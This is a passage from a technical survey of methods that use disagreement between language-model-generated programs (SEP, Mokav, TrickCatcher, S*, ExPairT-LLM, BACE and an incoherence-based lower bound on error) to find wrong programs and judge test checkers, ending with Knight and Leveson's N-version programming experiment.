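SEP closes more than half the gap between a random sample and a perfect choice. But without the example filter, it does slightly worse than CodeT, which also used no filter in this comparison. SEP's lead over CodeT may therefore come more from the public examples than from the solver. The reported experiments don't include picking a random program from those that pass the examples, so it isn't clear how much the grouping adds after the filter.

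The filter helps by removing groups of programs that share a mistake. Without it, the number of cases where the largest group was mostly wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench.

The constraints made almost no difference to which program SEP chose. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 64.7 percent of problems with them and 64.6 percent without. But they did make its comparisons between programs more accurate. Cho and colleagues examined every pair with at least one program that the benchmark accepts, and counted a pair as correct if SEP grouped two accepted programs together or separated an accepted program from a rejected one. Constraints raised the share of correct pairs from 72.1 to 86.6 percent. They also cut the time spent on symbolic analysis by 17 percent.

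As with AlphaCode's clusters, false differences do more harm when judging a checker than when choosing a program. HumanEval+ has no constraint blocks, so any distinguishing input that SEP finds there must still be checked for validity.

Some of SEP's apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark. Suppose two programs pass all the benchmark's tests, but CrossHair finds a valid input on which they return different answers. On a single-answer task, this proves that the benchmark has accepted a wrong program, yet the measure counts separating the two programs as a mistake by SEP. The published averages don't separate such cases from real errors.

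SEP needs no further calls to a language model. With ten samples per problem, it took an average of 21 minutes for HumanEval+ and 43 minutes for LiveCodeBench on a desktop processor. These times depend on running many problems in parallel, and the individual analysis times for LiveCodeBench add up to about 9 hours per model, or 75 seconds per problem. Generating CodeT's tests took an average of 3.1 hours for HumanEval+ and 11.4 hours for LiveCodeBench on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

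### When the solver finds no difference

A distinguishing input is easy to verify by running both programs on it, and this is worth doing because the tools have bugs. For example, CrossHair's release notes mention a bug, since fixed, that could make it report a difference between equivalent sets.

The programs are equivalent if CrossHair has covered every path and Z3 has proved that no input on any of them makes the outcomes differ. If the search runs out of time without finding a distinguishing input, the programs may still differ on a path it didn't reach, but SEP treats this timeout the same way as a proof of equivalence. According to CrossHair's documentation, finding no difference doesn't guarantee equivalence, and the tool probably can't detect differences in complex code.

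SEP sometimes groups programs that behave differently. Across all the models, benchmarks and sample sizes, 8,969 cases had at least two correct programs. In 303 of these, or 3.4 percent, the largest group contained a correct program but the group's representative was wrong. The benchmark's tests distinguished those two programs, so the search had missed a difference unless the wrong program was merely too slow. This count excludes groups with a correct representative and wrong members.

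Comparing programs only with representatives adds another source of error. True equivalence is transitive, meaning that if $p$ behaves like $r$ and $r$ behaves like $q$, then $p$ behaves like $q$, but "CrossHair found no difference in 15 seconds" is not. In the second-largest-number task, let $p$ be the sorting version, $q$ the version with `set`, and $r$ a long program that CrossHair can't analyse in time. CrossHair finds no difference between $r$ and either program, even though $p$ and $q$ differ.

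If SEP processes $r$ first, $p$ and $q$ both join $r$'s group. SEP then never compares $p$ with $q$, so it finds no disagreement. If it processes $p$ and $q$ first, it separates them on an input such as `[3,3,1]`, and $r$ then joins one of the two groups. Whether SEP reveals a false acceptance can therefore depend on the order in which it processes the programs.

Group sizes are also weaker evidence than they were for AlphaCode. AlphaCode ran every program on the same inputs, so two clusters of five showed that at least five programs were wrong. With SEP, two groups of five prove only that their representatives differ, so at least one program must be wrong. In general, $k$ groups prove that at least $k-1$ programs are wrong.

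Running every distinguishing input on all the accepted programs would fix part of this problem with little extra computation. For instance, $p$ and $q$ disagree on `[3,3,1]`, so running $r$ on that input would show that $r$ differs from at least one of them. This doesn't help when SEP processes $r$ first, because SEP then has no distinguishing input to run. Someone judging a checker could avoid that by comparing every pair of programs, which takes 45 searches for ten programs.

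### Sharma and David use disagreement to decide when to abstain

An earlier system uses CrossHair to decide whether to show the user a program at all. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, sample five programs per problem, group them by behaviour, and withhold the model's answer if the groups indicate too much uncertainty. In the simplest version of their method, the uncertainty is

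$$H=-\sum_{c}\log\frac{n_c}{n},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of programs in group $c$ and $n$ is the total. With base-10 logarithms, five programs in one group give 0, groups of 4 and 1 give about 0.8, and five separate groups give about 3.5.

Sharma and David compare every pair for up to 10 seconds, treat a timeout as equivalence, and then enforce transitivity. In the example above, CrossHair would find the difference between $p$ and $q$, but both comparisons with $r$ would time out, so the algorithm would put all three programs in one group. For judging a checker, this is a bigger problem than SEP's skipped comparison, because it discards proof that two of the programs differ.

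They tested the policy on LiveCodeBench with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 90 percent on the benchmark's tests. They removed some incorrect answers so that these wouldn't dominate the sample. The simplest version of the policy made the right decision 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent when the decision relied on the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers.

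Sharma and David report that the policy wrongly accepted an answer in 0.01 percent of decisions, although their introduction gives 0.02 percent. Neither figure can be a share of LiveCodeBench's 831 problems, because a single error would be 0.12 percent. The 0.01 in the table may be a fraction, meaning 1 percent, which would bring the table's totals close to 100 percent. The policy also wrongly rejected an answer in 20.3 percent of decisions.

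*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measures how far the programs' behaviour differs, which grouping alone does not. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on LiveCodeBench, its best measure correlated at -0.62 with a score that gives partial credit for correctness, compared with -0.24 for entropy over groups.

Like any comparison between programs, Sharma and David's policy misses mistakes that the programs share. It can also treat programs as reliable because the solver couldn't analyse them. CrossHair times out more often on programs that are harder to analyse, and each timeout lowers the measured uncertainty by grouping together programs that may differ.

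## S*, ExPairT-LLM and BACE ask a language model for a distinguishing input

A solver that runs out of time doesn't show where two programs might differ, but a language model can read both programs and suggest an input. For example, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` removes duplicates and `sorted(xs)[-2]` doesn't. A language model would probably detect this difference and suggest a list with a repeated number, while a fuzzer would have to generate such a list by chance.

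The suggestion can be wrong. For example, the list `[3,1,1]` contains a duplicate, but both programs return 1 on it because they disagree only on lists with a repeated maximum. Running both programs reveals the mistake, so a bad suggestion wastes little time and can't create a false disagreement. But running them doesn't show that an input is valid.

### Mokav suggests inputs and runs them

*Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a loop. The tool starts with two Python programs and an example input on which they agree. It shows the model both programs, a description of each that the model wrote earlier, and the example with its output. If a variable in both programs takes some value in only one of them, the prompt includes that too. The model writes ten inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on each. If none separates the programs, Mokav tells the model what happened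 on the first input and asks again, for up to ten rounds.

In one pair, both programs are the same contestant's attempts at a problem about whether sticks of given lengths can form a triangle. On `4 2 1 3`, both print `TRIANGLE`. The model suggested `5 2 1 3`, where the right answer is `SEGMENT` and one program prints `SIGMENT`. The misspelling is plain in the code, so the model only had to work out which lengths would make the program run that line.

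Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of programs from Codeforces, each made up of a contestant's last wrong submission and first accepted one. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mokav found a difference for 58.9 percent of pairs in the first round and 81.7 percent after ten. A simpler prompt, which included only one of the programs and no example, found a difference for 37.3 percent, even with 100 inputs per pair. Using GPT-4o raised Mokav's result to 85.5 percent.

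The example input mattered most. Without it, and without the execution data that depends on it, Mokav succeeded on only 26.3 percent of pairs. Etemadi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prompt no longer showing what type of input the programs took. Mokav doesn't give the model the task description, so the example was the main source of that information. Removing only the execution data gave 79.4 percent, compared with 80.1 to 81.7 percent across five runs of the full system, so the execution data added little.

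No model or setting found a difference for 178 of the pairs, mostly because finding one required exact arithmetic. In one pair, the programs differ only in that one computes `int(n / k)` and the other `int(n // k)`. The first uses floating-point division, which rounds large numbers. With $n=2^{53}+1$ and $k=1$, the first gives an even number and the second an odd one, and both programs then check whether the result is odd.

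These success rates would probably be lower on an accepted pool. One program in every pair had already failed a Codeforces test, whereas accepted programs have passed every test and may differ in subtler ways. Many accepted pairs won't differ on any input, so a failed search could mean either that the programs are equivalent or that the model missed a distinguishing input.

### Writing an input or writing a generator

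Mokav's model writes each input itself, but a model can instead write a generator, as it does for DIFUZZI. A model that writes out fifty numbers in sorted order may put one in the wrong place, which a generator can avoid by sorting every list it makes. In one of Mokav's pairs, a distinguishing input has to be a string of exactly 50 characters, and only GPT-4o wrote one. A generator can get the length right with `'a' * 50`. But a generator usually picks values at random, so it may miss a rare combination that a model could write down directly.

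Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* that 40.10 percent of the inputs a language model wrote directly from the tasks' stated constraints were invalid. The model could handle simple formats such as two integers, but struggled with constraints such as a square matrix whose rows increase. Most of their experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the figure is probably lower for current models.

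TrickCatcher looks for bugs in a program that already passes its tests. It has the model translate the input constraints into a Python script that generates inputs. It also asks the model to repair the program if the model finds a bug, and keeps the repaired versions that pass the tests. It then runs these versions and the original on the generated inputs. If any versions disagree with the original, TrickCatcher takes the most common output among those that disagree as correct and reports a bug.

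For example, one task is to decide whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. A program that only checks whether they add up to 17 passes all four existing tests but wrongly answers yes on `5 4 8`.

The table shows TrickCatcher's results, in percent, with up to ten repaired versions of each program. Precision is the share of reported test cases that expose a real bug. Recall is the share of inputs that expose a bug, leaving out those that raise a false alarm. F1 combines the two.

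| Buggy programs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 of another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written C++ | 69.6 | 29.4 | 41.3 | 25.0 |
| Human-written Python | 77.8 | 29.1 | 42.4 | 36.2 |
| AI-written Python | 83.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

Liu and colleagues give 35.8 as the best competing result on the AI-written programs, but they also report 45.3 for just asking the model to repair the program. With DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, TrickCatcher reached 90.4 percent precision and 44.0 percent recall on the same programs.

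Much of the precision comes from the generator. On the C++ programs, using a generator instead of directly written inputs raised precision from 47 to 70 percent and recall from 25 to 29 percent. Liu and colleagues also ran TrickCatcher on correct programs, where every alarm is false. None of its false alarms came from an invalid input, while a competing method that wrote inputs directly raised about 26 false alarms from invalid inputs per 100 inputs. This comparison doesn't count invalid inputs on which all the programs agreed, but those do no harm when the aim is to find disagreements.

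TrickCatcher still raised up to five false alarms per 100 inputs on correct programs, all because it took a wrong output to be the correct one. Someone judging the test suite would count these as successes, because a repaired version had passed the same tests as the correct program and then disagreed with it on a valid input. On a single-answer task, this means the suite had accepted a wrong program.

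TrickCatcher's model sees only the task description when it writes the generator, so it can't aim at a difference between particular programs.

### S* and LLMCodeChoice compare programs that already differ

S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) generates 16 programs and revises each up to twice using the public examples. It then runs the programs on inputs written by a model and groups them by their outputs, as AlphaCode does. For each pair of groups, S* shows a model one program from each and asks for new inputs that distinguish the two. It runs both programs on these inputs and shows the results to the model, which picks the better program. S* returns a random program from the group with the most wins.

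The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved with eight samples from each of four models. Every method starts with the public examples. "Generated tests" then picks the program that passes the most model-written tests, and "model as judge" has a model compare pairs of programs without using distinguishing inputs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
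|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Generated tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Model as judge | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| S* | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

The comparison with the judge comes closest to isolating the effect of the distinguishing inputs. S* beats the judge by 1.0 to 2.8 points, or 1.8 on average, in single runs. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that generated tests don't help, based on a printed average of 53.1 percent. But the four results for generated tests actually average 55.3 percent, above the 53.8 percent for public examples alone.

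S* requests new inputs only for programs from different groups, which have already disagreed on at least one input. The new inputs can give the model a clearer case to judge, but they don't reveal differences in behaviour between programs in the same group. Testing a checker would require making the same request for programs that have agreed so far.

LLMCodeChoice, a system from 2024, also asks a model to choose between the outputs that different programs gave on an input. Choosing the output most likely to be correct is easier than producing the right one from scratch. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2026), in *ExPairT-LLM*, point out that LLMCodeChoice finds its distinguishing inputs by fuzzing and symbolic execution, without using the model. LLMCodeChoice improved on CodeT by 3.6 to 7 percent on HumanEval and MBPP, but that gain combines the effect of the inputs with the effect of having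 the model choose between outputs.

### ExPairT-LLM looks for differences inside the winning group

ExPairT-LLM alternates between choosing outputs and looking for new inputs. It begins by running 25 candidate programs on five inputs and grouping the programs by their outputs. For each pair of groups, it gives a language model the task, the inputs and both sets of outputs, and the model chooses the more suitable set. ExPairT-LLM keeps only the group whose outputs were chosen most often.

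ExPairT-LLM then compares the first program in the winning group with each of the others. The model must either give a valid input on which the two programs differ or answer that it can't find one. ExPairT-LLM runs both programs on any input it receives. If the outputs differ, it regroups the programs using that input and starts another round of comparisons. If no proposed input separates any pair, it returns the first program.

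Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with the task of returning a string's length. On "Banana", `len(s)` and a program that always returns 6 give the same output, so they are put in the same group. The model generates "Apple", which separates them because `len(s)` returns 5.

Their ablation isolates the effect of the search better than the S* ablation does. On HumanEval, where five models wrote the programs and OpenAI's o1-mini answered the questions, skipping the search inside the winning group lowered the success rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Keeping the search but choosing the largest group instead of comparing outputs lowered it by 24.6 points. These figures exclude problems where all or none of the candidates were correct. The larger drop may partly reflect o1-mini's strength, since it was much more capable than some of the models that wrote the programs, such as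 a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

In Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's experiment, o1-mini was better at recognising a correct output than at finding a distinguishing input. For pairs with one correct and one incorrect program, it found a distinguishing input 72 percent of the time when CodeLlama had written the programs and 61 percent when DeepSeek-Coder had. It chose the right output in 87 percent of comparisons for CodeLlama's programs and 96 percent for DeepSeek-Coder's.

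Comparing every program only with the first one can also miss differences. Suppose a group contains four correct programs and one incorrect one, and the model has a 61 percent chance of separating a correct program from an incorrect one. If a correct program comes first, ExPairT-LLM compares it with the incorrect program only once, so the chance of success is 61 percent. If the incorrect program comes first, ExPairT-LLM compares it with all four correct ones, and at least one comparison succeeds with probability $1-0.39^4$, or about 98 percent. Averaged over random orders, the chance is about 68 percent. This calculation uses a formula by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, who assume that the attempts are independent, but a model that overlooks a difference once may well overlook it again.

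ExPairT-LLM asked the language model an average of 25.7 questions per HumanEval problem, of which 9.6 were requests for a distinguishing input. Someone testing a checker would skip the step that chooses between groups of programs, because it discards programs that might reveal other false acceptances. Asking about every pair of 25 accepted programs would take 300 requests, but fewer might be enough because each input could separate many pairs.

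### BACE starts from the tests that both programs pass

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) comes closest to the search needed to judge a test suite. It keeps a population of programs and a population of tests, and has a language model revise both over ten rounds. It assigns each program and each generated test an estimated probability of being correct, called a belief, and updates these beliefs as it runs the programs on the tests. It treats the examples in the task description as correct throughout.

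BACE looks for differences between programs that get the same result on every test, which CodeT treats as equivalent because their rows in the pass matrix are identical. It shows a model two such programs and tests that both pass, and asks for a Python generator whose inputs are likely to separate them. It then runs both programs on those inputs. Silva and Perera adapted the method from Mokav, but their model sees the existing tests instead of a single example and writes a generator instead of individual inputs.

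Suppose the tests for the second-largest-number task are `f([1,2,3]) = 2`, `f([3,1,2]) = 2` and `f([-1,-5,-3]) = -3`. The sorting, heap and `set` versions pass all three. Given the sorting and `set` versions, the model can infer that `set` matters only when a list repeats a number, and that none of the test lists does.

It could therefore write a generator that draws numbers from 1 to 3, which makes repeats common. The two programs disagree on 12 of the 27 lists of three such numbers, so ten random lists would miss the difference only about 0.3 percent of the time. A generator based only on the task description might draw numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the programs disagree on only 0.15 percent of those lists.

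This approach suits an accepted pool because BACE starts searching at the point where CodeT and ACES can no longer tell programs apart. The model can use the tests to look for cases the suite doesn't already cover. Someone judging a suite could run this step alone, using the accepted programs and the suite's own tests, which would also give the model examples of valid inputs.

Mokav's ablation supports only the last of these benefits. Without an example, its success rate fell mainly because the model no longer had the input format, which BACE's model can also get from the task description. The ablation doesn't show whether giving a model several tests makes it more likely to target the cases they omit.

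When two programs disagree, BACE turns the input into two new tests, each with one program's output as the expected answer. If the programs return 3 and 1 on `[3,3,1]`, it adds `f([3,3,1]) = 3` and `f([3,3,1]) = 1`. Silva and Perera write that one of the two must be wrong. On a single-answer task, both are wrong if neither program is right.

The beliefs then determine which test BACE trusts. If a program with belief $b$ passes a test, BACE multiplies the odds that the test is correct by

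$$\frac{b+\beta(1-b)}{\alpha b+\gamma(1-b)},$$

although it can dampen the update. Here $\alpha$ is the chance that a correct program passes a wrong test, $\beta$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $\gamma$ the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Silva and Perera set these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. If $b$ is 0.8, a pass multiplies the odds by about 6.5, and a similar formula for failures multiplies them by about 0.18.

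The sorting and `set` versions had identical results before the new tests, so if BACE started with equal beliefs in them, those beliefs are still equal. Each version passes one new test and fails the other, so together they favour neither test, and the result depends on the other programs. The heap version returns 3, which raises the odds of the first test and lowers those of the second. If only distinct values count, this shifts BACE towards the wrong test. The programs still disagree on `[3,3,1]`, so at least one is wrong on either reading, and a judgement of the suite wouldn't depend on which test BACE favours.

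Silva and Perera use these disagreements to keep the programs varied. When a new test splits a group of programs, BACE tries to keep the most credible one from each part, so a later round can build on either. With GPT-OSS-120b, the full system solved 49.6 percent of 37 hard LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 44.1 percent when it revised the programs but not the tests. The gap is about two problems, no larger than the variation between runs. The full system also revises its ordinary tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching for distinguishing inputs.

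### Finding a disagreement and naming the right output

The systems use a model for two jobs, and mistakes in each have different consequences. When a model looks for an input on which programs disagree, running the programs filters out every input on which their outputs match. If the model misses a difference, the checker looks better than it is. A missed difference can't cause the checker to be wrongly blamed for an error, but an invalid input can.

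When a language model picks which output is correct, running the programs can't confirm its choice. In ExPairT-LLM, even o1-mini chose wrongly in 4 to 13 percent of comparisons. These errors don't matter for testing a checker on a task where each input has only one correct output, because a disagreement between two accepted programs already proves that the checker accepted a wrong one.

The choice matters when a disagreement might come from an ambiguity. A model may favor 3 over 1 on `[3,3,1]` because of something in the task description, or only because that reading seems more common. ExPairT-LLM's prompt allows only "Program 1" or "Program 2", so the model can't reply that both outputs are acceptable. A prompt for judging checkers would need that option, and a person might still have to rule on the answer.

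A specific input makes such a ruling easier, because the task's author can decide, without reading either program, whether `f([3,3,1])` should return 3 or 1. The input-output pairs selected by LLMCodeChoice helped its developers find ambiguous and incomplete task descriptions in the benchmarks, as well as incorrect reference solutions.

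## Incoherence turns disagreement into a lower bound on error

Counting how often programs disagree gives a minimum for how often they are wrong, without anyone having to judge which output is right. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin and colleagues proved this for programs sampled from a language model.

### Two probabilities and a factor of two

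Take a single-answer task whose correct function is $f^*$, and let $X$ be a random valid input. If $p$ is a program that the model writes for the task, its pointwise error is

$$E=\mathbb{P}\left(p(X)\neq f^*(X)\right).$$

Now let the model write a second program $q$, independently of the first. The pointwise incoherence is

$$I=\mathbb{P}\left(p(X)\neq q(X)\right).$$

Measuring $E$ requires the correct outputs, while measuring $I$ only requires running programs. Valentin and colleagues prove that $I\leq 2E$, in three steps:

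1. If $p(X)\neq q(X)$, the correct output can match at most one of them, so $p$ or $q$ is wrong on $X$.
2. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most the probability that $p$ or $q$ is wrong.
3. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is $E+E$.

The factor of two arises because a disagreement may involve only one wrong program. If 2 percent of programs are wrong, almost 4 percent of pairs contain a wrong one.

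For the four programs in the second-largest-number task and lists of three numbers from 1 to 3, $I$ is 5/18, or about 28 percent, so the error must be at least 14 percent. If duplicates count, the version with `set` is wrong on 12 of the 27 lists, `xs[-2]` is wrong on 10, and the other two programs are always right. The actual error is then 22/108, or 20 percent. If only distinct values count, and a list with one distinct value should raise an exception, the actual error is 37 percent. The bound holds in both cases because the proof works for any function $f^*$.

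Valentin and colleagues also define functional incoherence, a version for whole programs. It is the probability that two programs differ on at least one input, and it is at most twice the probability that a program is wrong on at least one input. It corresponds to the share of pairs for which a perfect search would find an input on which they differ. No algorithm can compute it for all programs, so the experiments use the pointwise version.

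### A sharper bound for one input

Running many programs on the same input gives a better bound. If the most common output has a share $s$, at most that share of the programs can be right, so at least $1-s$ of them are wrong. Averaging over inputs gives

$$E\geq 1-\mathbb{E}[s(X)].$$

If ten programs return ten different outputs, two programs drawn at random with replacement disagree 90 percent of the time. Halving that gives a lower bound of 45 percent on the error rate, but at least nine of the ten programs are wrong.

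The sharper bound is never lower than half the disagreement rate. On one input, two draws both give the most common output with probability $s^2$, so they agree with at least that probability. The disagreement rate is therefore at most $1-s^2=(1-s)(1+s)$, which is at most $2(1-s)$. In the running example, no output is ever more common than the correct one, so the sharper bound is 20 percent, which equals the actual error if duplicates count.

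### The bound for an accepted pool

Valentin and colleagues apply their theorem to everything a model writes and don't consider programs that have passed a checker. Their proof extends to that case without any change. Let $p$ and $q$ be independent draws from the programs that a checker accepts, and write $E_A$ and $I_A$ for their error and disagreement rate. A disagreement still means that at least one of the two is wrong, and each is still wrong with the same probability $E_A$. Therefore

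$$E_A\geq\tfrac12 I_A.$$

Half the rate at which pairs of accepted programs disagree is thus a lower bound on their error rate. If accepted programs disagree on 6 percent of inputs, they give wrong outputs at least 3 percent of the time on average. At least 3 percent of accepted programs must also be wrong on some input, since all the wrong outputs come from such programs.

One can draw independently from the accepted programs by sampling from the model and discarding whatever the checker rejects. This works if the checker judges each program separately. ConVerTest doesn't judge them separately, because it chooses its tests according to how the candidates agree with each other.

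The inequality doesn't require independence, because step 3 holds for any two events. We can therefore draw two different programs from a finite pool, which raises the lower bound in the running example from 14 to 19 percent. Independence matters for conclusions about programs the model hasn't written yet.

### How many comparisons are enough

Each trial in the theory uses two newly generated programs and a new input. To estimate $I$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the published theorem requires at most

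$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

trials. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 trials.

Checking whether the rate exceeds some threshold takes far fewer. If the rate is above $\epsilon$, each trial shows agreement with probability below $1-\epsilon$, so $N$ trials in a row all do so with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

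$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}\right\rceil.$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 299 independent trials. If none produces a disagreement, we can be 95 percent confident that the disagreement rate is at most 1 percent. A single disagreement proves that the rate is above zero, but not that it is above 1 percent.

These 299 trials would need 598 programs per task, and each program requires a call to a language model. Valentin and colleagues instead generate ten programs and repeatedly draw pairs from them, so the guarantee covers those ten programs but not the model that wrote them.

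Suppose a model writes a correct program 90 percent of the time and otherwise writes one that is wrong on every input. Two new programs will disagree at least 18 percent of the time. But a pool of ten has a 35 percent chance of containing no wrong program, and then testing more inputs will never produce a disagreement. More generally, when ten programs all behave alike, we can be 95 percent confident only that the model writes programs that behave differently less than about 26 percent of the time.

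Reusing the pool also lowers the measured rate slightly. With $m$ programs, a draw picks the same program twice with probability $1/m$, so the average measured rate is $1-1/m$ times the true one. This makes the lower bound more conservative.

A disagreement within a fixed pool of programs still proves that the checker accepted a wrong program. Only a result of zero disagreements is weaker evidence when the pool is fixed, so anyone reporting one should state the number of programs as well as the number of inputs.

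### Results for 16 models

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks. They compared ten programs per task on 1,000 inputs made by mutating the benchmarks' test inputs. They then used the benchmarks' reference solutions to measure the error.

On average, the programs disagreed on 69 percent of the MBPP tasks where a model made any errors, and on 66 percent of such HumanEval tasks. Valentin and colleagues call this share the detection rate. On tasks without a disagreement, the average error was 19 percent on MBPP, compared with 30 percent on all MBPP tasks, and 5 percent on HumanEval, compared with 11 percent on all HumanEval tasks.

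The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives some of the HumanEval results, in percent.

| Model | Error | Incoherence | Detection rate | Error on tasks without a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 19.5 | 92 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 4.8 | 70 | 4.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3 | 0.7 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1 | 0.8 | 28 | 5.3 |
| Average of all 16 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 66 | 4.7 |

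Agreement is good evidence of correctness for Llama, whose error falls from 21.4 to 2.6 percent on tasks without a disagreement, but it is almost no evidence for Claude 4 Opus. The lower bound for Opus is about 0.3 percent, while its actual error is nearly 20 times higher. The two Claude models had the lowest error of the 16 models on HumanEval, but when they made a mistake, they usually made it in all ten programs.

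With GPT-4o, generating 50 programs instead of 10 raised the detection rate from 72 to 81 percent on MBPP (Valentin and colleagues give the gain as eight percentage points) and from 70 to 82 percent on HumanEval. It also raised the cost for MBPP from $9 to $44. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 added only about six points on each benchmark. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's samples more varied, had a larger effect. Going from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate on MBPP from 54 to 81 percent.

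Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by the share of tasks with a disagreement and by the share with an error. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and the researchers conclude that incoherence can reliably replace evaluation against reference solutions. That conclusion is too strong, since the correlation between error and incoherence on individual tasks averaged only 0.56 and 0.69. A model that always wrote the same wrong program would also rank best by incoherence. The rankings agreed for 16 models run at the same temperature, but a developer could improve a model's position in the incoherence ranking just by lowering its temperature.

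### Disagreements that aren't errors

Valentin and colleagues report no false positives, meaning no disagreement without an error. Apart from sampling noise, their experiment couldn't have found any, because they treat each benchmark's reference solution as $f^*$. Whenever two programs disagree, at least one differs from the reference and counts as wrong.

That is a reasonable definition when a task is ambiguous but its author had one meaning in mind. Whichever reading is correct, some programs are wrong on `[3,3,1]`, so the bound is correct, although the errors may be due to the task description rather than the model. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* lists ambiguous descriptions and incorrect reference solutions among the threats to its results.

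The bound can fail if the task allows several correct answers for the same input. If a program may return any shortest path through a network, two correct programs can disagree on every network with a tie. The incoherence is then above zero even though the error is zero.

Invalid inputs cause the same problem. The mutations preserve an input's type, so a list of numbers remains a list of numbers, but Valentin and colleagues describe no check of the task's other conditions. One mutation deletes a list element, which can turn `[3,5]` into the invalid list `[5]`. If the sorting version were the reference, the experiment would then count the heap version as wrong.

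A correction can allow for such cases. Let $b$ be the probability that two programs disagree on $X$ although neither output is wrong, either because the input is invalid or because the task allows both. Every other disagreement involves a wrong output, so $I\leq 2E+b$, and therefore

$$E\geq\frac{I-b}{2}.$$

A person can estimate $b$ by examining a random sample of disagreements. If accepted programs disagree 10 percent of the time and 40 percent of the sampled disagreements are harmless, $b$ is about 4 percent and the lower bound falls from 5 to 3 percent.

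### Comparing two checkers fairly

If one checker has a lower disagreement rate than another, it may be rejecting more wrong programs. But its candidates may also have been more alike, or the search for differences may have been weaker. To rule out these last two explanations, the checkers should be compared on the same candidates, with the same inputs and search budget.

The simplest way to compare two checkers is to run all the candidates on all the inputs before applying either checker. Each checker then determines only which recorded outputs to compare. The inputs should not come from either checker's tests, because programs that pass a test usually agree on its input. If a solver or a language model searches for differences instead, the budget should be fixed per pair of programs. With a fixed total budget, the pairs left by a strict checker would be searched more thoroughly than those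 left by a lenient one, because there are fewer of them.

The table compares several checkers on the second-largest-number task, where duplicates count. The candidates are the usual four programs and `max(xs)`. The inputs are the 27 lists of three numbers from 1 to 3. The disagreement rate is between two different programs.

| Checker | Programs accepted | Disagreement rate | Lower bound on error | Actual error | Correct programs accepted |
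|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 48% | 24% | 27% | 2 of 2 |
| `f([1,2,3]) = 2` | 4 | 37% | 19% | 20% | 2 of 2 |
| The same, plus `f([3,1,2]) = 2` | 3 | 30% | 15% | 15% | 2 of 2 |
| The same, plus `f([3,3,1]) = 3` | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 2 |
| `f([1,2,3]) = 2` and `f([3,1,2]) = 1` | 1 | no pairs | none | 37% | 0 of 2 |

The rate at which candidates disagree before filtering gives a baseline. A rate of 5 percent after filtering is impressive if it was 50 percent before, but not if it was 6 percent.

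Disagreement can't show that the last checker rejects correct programs, so comparing two checkers also requires testing whether they accept correct programs. One way is to run both checkers on programs already known to be correct, for at least some of the tasks. Without such programs, a person can work out the right output on a few distinguishing inputs and see whether either checker rejected the programs that returned it.

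Even then, a lower bound can't show which checker is better. A checker with a bound of 2 percent may let through more errors than one with a bound of 5 percent if its accepted programs share more mistakes. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared the same candidate pools with and without the public-example filter, because they could identify the wrong programs using the benchmarks' full tests.

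### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

How much error a lower bound misses depends on how often programs fail together. In the 1986 experiment behind Knight's report, he and Nancy Leveson used 27 student programs to study joint failures in N-version programming with a majority vote. The vote is most valuable if the versions fail independently, because two versions that each fail on one in a thousand inputs would then fail together on only one in a million.

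*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes Knight and Leveson's experiment and repeats it with AI agents. In the original, each student independently wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The program checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and produces 241 true-or-false values. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main run of a million. Knight and Leveson compared the versions with a reference program and counted any wrong value as a failure.

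They used each version's failure rate to calculate how many coincident failures to expect if the versions failed independently, and found more than that. The same team later traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

The result may reflect these particular students more than programming in general. Ron and colleagues list the shared specification and university curriculum as the main confounding factors. In a partial replication with a different problem, Hatton also found that failures were not independent, which makes it less likely that the missile task alone was responsible.

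Hatton accepted the result but questioned its importance, arguing that several versions can be more reliable than one even if their failures are correlated. This is a fair defence of majority voting, which can succeed when one version out of three is wrong. But it doesn't support treating agreement as evidence of correctness, because versions that share a mistake give the same wrong answer.

### Why independent programs fail together

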